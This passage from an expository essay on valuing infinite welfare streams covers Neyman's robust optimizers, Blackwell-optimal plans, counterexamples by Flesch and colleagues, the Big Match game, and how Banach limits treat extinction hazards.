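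Switching at date T is worth 1.25 − 1/2ᵀ⁺³, and never switching is worth 1. Switching at any date is therefore better than never switching, but switching one date later is always better still. This differs from the time inconsistency of mixed valuations, because even a planner who could commit to a plan at date 0 would have no best plan to choose. Neither half of the valuation causes the problem alone. Under discounting with d = ½, never switching is best, and under the other half, all switching dates are equally good.

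If the second half of the weight were an average over the first million dates, the best switching date would be 18. This example illustrates Neyman's treatment of mixed valuations as imprecise descriptions of ordinary ones. He imagines a decision-maker who knows how to discount the near future and wants to give the very distant future 30% of the weight, but cannot say how to spread that 30% over time. She needs a plan that is nearly best however she spreads it, provided she spreads it late and thinly enough.

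### Plans that are nearly best for many valuations

Neyman makes this precise for valuations that satisfy the cumulative-total principle. The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights on any single date. For a margin ε, a plan is a *robust ε-optimizer* at a valuation V if V has a neighbourhood such that, for any two valuations U and W in it, the plan's value under U is at least the highest value of any plan under W, minus ε.

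A robust optimizer must be nearly best under each valuation near V, and those valuations must also nearly agree on how much the best plan is worth. If the doubling stream were the only option, it would be best under every patient valuation. But some of these valuations put its worth at ⅓ and others at ⅔, so it is not a robust optimizer for any margin below ⅓.

The distance between any two patient valuations is zero, so every neighbourhood of one contains all the others. It also contains the averages over sufficiently many dates and exponential discounting with d sufficiently close to 1. A robust plan therefore has to do well under all these valuations.

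Neyman illustrates the idea with a choice between a constant stream of 1 and streams that give 2 at dates 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to some last good date, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the planner knows only that no date has a weight above 0.01 and that the weights never increase. Without its payoff at date 0, each alternative is worth at most 1 by the cumulative-total principle, and the 2 at date 0 adds at most 0.02, so the constant stream is never more than 0.02 short of the best. Each alternative has a last good date, so its average over a long enough period is close to 0.

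His Theorem 5 shows that every finite Markov decision process has a robust ε-optimizer at every valuation, for every positive ε. The proof shows how to find one. The planner picks a date after which the weights on single dates add up to very little, and from then on aims for the best long-run average. For the earlier dates, she solves an ordinary finite problem by working backwards, valuing the final situation at the best long-run average attainable from it. In the example of staying or switching, this means staying until the chosen date and then switching. If that date is 10, the plan falls short of the unattainable 1.25 by about 0.0001. A further theorem implies that a finite list of plans contains, for each valuation, a robust ε-optimizer.

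For patient valuations, the planner can reach the optimum exactly, not just come within a margin of it. A plan is *stationary* if its action depends only on the current situation, and *Blackwell optimal* if it is also best under discounting for every d close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a plan always exists. There are finitely many stationary plans without coin tosses, and the discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in d. Two different ratios can be equal at only finitely many values of d, so the ranking of these plans stops changing once d is close enough to 1.

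A Blackwell-optimal plan is optimal under every patient valuation. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, extends this to every Banach limit. The extension holds because the plan has steady window averages. Each situation has a "head start", which is how much extra welfare it will eventually bring compared with the long-run average. Under the plan, expected welfare at each date equals the long-run average plus the expected fall in the head start between that date and the next. Over a window of N dates these falls cancel except at the two ends, so total expected welfare differs from N times the average by no more than a constant, which does not depend on where the window starts. A similar argument shows that no other plan's total can exceed N times that average by more than a constant. Dividing by N and applying Sucheston's formula shows that every Banach limit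 assigns the Blackwell-optimal plan its long-run average and assigns no plan a higher value.

### Weights that leave no best plan

Shift invariance is essential to this result. Flesch and colleagues consider a problem in which dates come in pairs, (0, 1), (2, 3) and so on. In each pair, the planner gives one date welfare 1 and the other 0. Every window of N dates then has total welfare within 1 of N/2, so a Banach limit values every plan at ½.

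Other purely finitely additive weights do not treat the two dates of a pair alike. One valuation can apply a patient valuation to the even dates alone, and another can apply the same one to the odd dates alone. Each gives some plan the value 1. But the two values of any plan add up to 1, so under one of the valuations the plan is worth at least ½ less than the best plan. Both valuations give every single date a weight of zero, and the distance between them in Neyman's sense is zero. No plan can therefore be robust with a margin below ½. Neyman notes that also requiring strong Pareto and weights on single dates that never increase would not restore the theorem, because the failure comes from the weight that belongs to no single date.

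Flesch and colleagues use the same problem to show that a single set of such weights can leave no optimal plan. Half of their weight is spread evenly over the first dates of the pairs. The other half lies entirely on the second dates of every second pair, and also entirely on those of every fourth pair, every eighth pair and so on. This is possible because no date belongs to all of these sets.

The planner can gain the second half of the weight by choosing the second date in every 1,024th pair and the first date in all the others. She loses only 1/1,024 of the first half, so the plan is worth 1 − 1/2,048. Choosing the second date in every 2,048th pair is better still, but no plan is worth 1. If she chooses the second date in a positive share of pairs, she loses that share of the first half. If the share is zero, she gains nothing from the second half, because it is a limit of averages over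 evenly spaced pairs, and these averages all give zero weight to a set with a share of zero. The proof also covers plans that use coin tosses.

### How far agreement on plans goes

These results weaken the objection that nobody can specify the patient valuation they are using. The two planners who value Lauwers's stream of first digits at 1/9 and 5/9 would still choose the same plan in any finite Markov decision process. They could find that plan without knowing which ultrafilters they are using, because Blackwell optimality is defined only in terms of discounting.

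But the rules of such a process do not change with the date, so only the planner's own choices can produce swings in ever longer cycles, and she never needs to produce them. Suppose instead that harvests follow the digit pattern whatever anyone does, and the planners must choose between farming and a steady income of ⅓. One prefers the income and the other prefers farming, as before. The planners can therefore agree when the world behaves the same way at all dates, which is a substantial assumption about the far future. When that assumption fails, they can still use the incomplete ranking that all patient valuations share.

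### Repeated games

Game theorists have used Banach limits for some time. In an undiscounted repeated game, the same players meet at every date and care only about their long-run payoffs. Their average payoffs may never converge, so game theorists need a rule for evaluating them. Marinacci describes the lower limit of the running averages as the standard rule, and connects it with the folk theorems of Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and of Ariel Rubinstein. These theorems show how patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who deviates.

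*Strong and safe Nash equilibrium in some repeated 3-player games* (2017) instead uses a Banach limit to define each player's payoff. Hart (1982), in *Non-zero-sum two-person repeated games with incomplete information*, studies games in which one player knows the payoffs and the other must infer them from play. He notes that equilibrium could be defined using Banach limits, or a discount factor tending to 1, without changing the set of possible equilibrium payoffs. The choice of Banach limit therefore doesn't matter there, much as it doesn't in a finite decision problem.

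In other games it matters a great deal. In the Big Match, which Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson analysed in a 1968 paper, two players choose simultaneously at each date. She goes left or right, aiming to keep his payoff low, and he continues or stops. As long as he continues, he receives 1 when she goes right and 0 when she goes left. If he stops, his payoff is fixed forever, at 1 if she went left at that date and at 0 if she went right.

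She can hold his expected payoff to ½ by tossing a fair coin at each date. Under patient valuations, he can guarantee himself payoffs as close to ½ as he likes, and the same strategy works for all such valuations. But Neyman constructs a Banach limit under which he cannot guarantee himself more than 0.

To see why, suppose she goes left with probability 0.01 at each date. Whenever he stops, he wins with probability 0.01. If he never stops, she goes right at 99% of dates, so a patient valuation gives him 0.99. However, her choices almost surely include runs of left of every length, and a Banach limit can put all its weight on these runs, which makes continuing worthless. The hard part of the proof is to find one Banach limit that does this against every strategy he might use. If half the weight goes to a patient valuation and half to this Banach limit, the most he can guarantee is ⅓. A valuation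 that concentrates on rare stretches of dates is therefore more dangerous when there is an opponent than when a planner decides alone. This is a further reason to prefer patient valuations to other Banach limits.

### A constant chance of extinction

So far we have assumed that every generation will exist. Suppose instead that welfare is 1 in each year until humanity goes extinct and 0 afterwards, and that the chance of extinction each year is h > 0. Expected welfare in year t is then (1 − h)ᵗ, which tends to zero as t grows, so every Banach limit of expected welfare is zero, however small h is.

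With a hazard of 1% a year, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and with a hazard of 0.1% it can expect to last 1,000. A Banach limit assigns both prospects the same value, whether people flourish or suffer until the end. Discounting with d = 0.99 gives the first prospect a value of 0.50 and the second a value of 0.91.

In this case there was no need for a Banach limit to begin with. The expected total of welfare is finite, so one can simply add it up:

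x₀ + (1 − h)·x₁ + (1 − h)²·x₂ + …

Apart from a constant factor, this is exponential discounting with d = 1 − h. It gives equal weight to the welfare of all generations that come to exist, and discounts later ones only because they may never exist. Sidgwick allowed this reason for discounting, and Stern's rate of 0.1% is based on it.

Neyman's theorems do not help here. If every available action carries at least some fixed risk of extinction, all plans have a long-run average of zero, so all are optimal under every patient valuation. Under discounting, they are all nearly optimal only when d is extremely close to 1. With a hazard of 0.1%, the discounted value of survival falls below 0.01 only when d exceeds about 0.99999. A Blackwell-optimal plan still takes the lower hazard, because this gives a higher discounted value for every d between 0 and 1. In finite problems, a planner who favors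 Banach limits should therefore look for a Blackwell-optimal plan, not just any plan that maximizes a Banach limit.

### Hazards that fall over time

Extinction risk might decline, for instance if humanity learns to manage its most dangerous technologies. The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each year. If no year brings certain extinction, this product is positive exactly when the yearly extinction risks have a finite sum.

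Hazards of 1/(t + 100) and 100/(t + 100)² in year t both start at 1%. By year 900 they have fallen to 0.1% and 0.01%. Under the first, the chance of surviving until date t is 99/(t + 99), which tends to zero. Under the second, the chance of surviving forever is about 36.5%.

A Banach limit values the first prospect at 0 and the second at 0.365. In general, let S be the chance of surviving forever and x the stream of welfare people have while they survive. The value is then S·V(x), because expected welfare at each date is the chance of having survived so far times xₜ, which differs from S·xₜ by an amount that tends to zero. Neyman uses the same step to value the Big Match, where payoffs before the game stops count only through the chance that it never stops.

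With a Banach limit, then, only permanent survival counts. Under the second hazard, removing the 1% risk in year 0 would raise S from 36.5% to 36.9%, and that gain would outweigh any loss to the first million generations. If later years instead had a constant hazard of 0.1%, removing the same risk would be worth nothing.

This leads to strange gambles. Suppose one policy reduces the yearly hazard to one in a billion, forever. Another brings a 99% chance of immediate extinction and otherwise makes humanity permanently safe. Humanity can expect to survive a billion years under the first policy, but a Banach limit values it at 0 and the second at 0.01, so it ranks the second higher. Cumulative totals of expected welfare also rank the second higher, but only after about 100 billion years. It is hard to accept that such a remote possibility should decide the matter, particularly since past experience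 could never show that a tiny hazard is falling fast enough for permanent survival to be possible.

Uncertainty about the hazard does not remove the problem. If h is constant but unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of surviving until date t is 1/(t + 1). The expected number of years is then infinite, so the simple sum no longer works, but a Banach limit still gives the value 0. If the planner assigns a 1% probability to a hazard of exactly zero, the value becomes at least 0.01, all of it from that possibility.

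### Expected values and expected streams

These calculations first took the expected welfare at each date and then valued the resulting stream. One could instead value each possible stream and take the expectation of those values. For any linear, monotone and normalised valuation, linearity makes the two methods agree if there are finitely many possible streams. They also agree if the possible streams form an infinite list and all lie between a fixed floor and ceiling, because the streams late in the list together have almost no probability. This covers a random date of extinction, as long as nothing else is uncertain.

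With a separate coin toss at every date, there are uncountably many possible streams. Both methods still give the same result for countably additive weights. For patient valuations, they agree whenever the running averages converge with probability one, and both then give the expected long-run average. Otherwise the second method may give no answer because, as Flesch and colleagues point out, the value of a stream need not be a measurable function of the outcomes of the tosses, and if it isn't, its expectation is undefined. Medial limits, where they exist, avoid this problem because they are measurable by definition. The first method always gives an answer, since the stream of expected welfare is also bounded.

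Neyman shows in Theorem 6 that the gap does not matter for choices in a finite Markov decision process. For patient valuations, one can score each possible stream of the recommended plan by the lower limit of its running averages, and each possible stream of any rival plan by the upper limit. These limits are measurable, so their expectations exist. Although this scoring favors the rival, the recommended plan's expected score is at least as high, up to the chosen margin.

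In games, the order of taking expectations and limits can matter. Hart's definition of equilibrium takes the expectation of average payoffs first, then the limit. He reports that an example he found with Jean-François Mertens rules out strengthening the definition by reversing the order, even when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Cautious rules, which value a stream at the lowest of several valuations, run into difficulty when the stream depends on a coin toss. Suppose heads brings the doubling stream and tails brings its mirror image, with good and bad dates swapped. Expected welfare is ½ at every date, so a planner who applies the lower limit of the running averages to the expected stream values the gamble at ½ and prefers it to a constant 0.4. But each of the two possible streams has a lower limit of ⅓, so however the coin lands, she will then prefer the constant 0.4. She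 can avoid this certain regret by valuing each stream first and then taking the expectation, but she then rejects a gamble whose expected welfare is higher than 0.4 at every date.

This conflict cannot arise with a single patient valuation v. If v assigns ⅓ to the doubling stream, it assigns ⅔ to the mirror image, and the gamble is worth ½ by either method. Linearity thus has a practical advantage under uncertainty, although the planner would need to know v to say which side of the coin gives the better stream.
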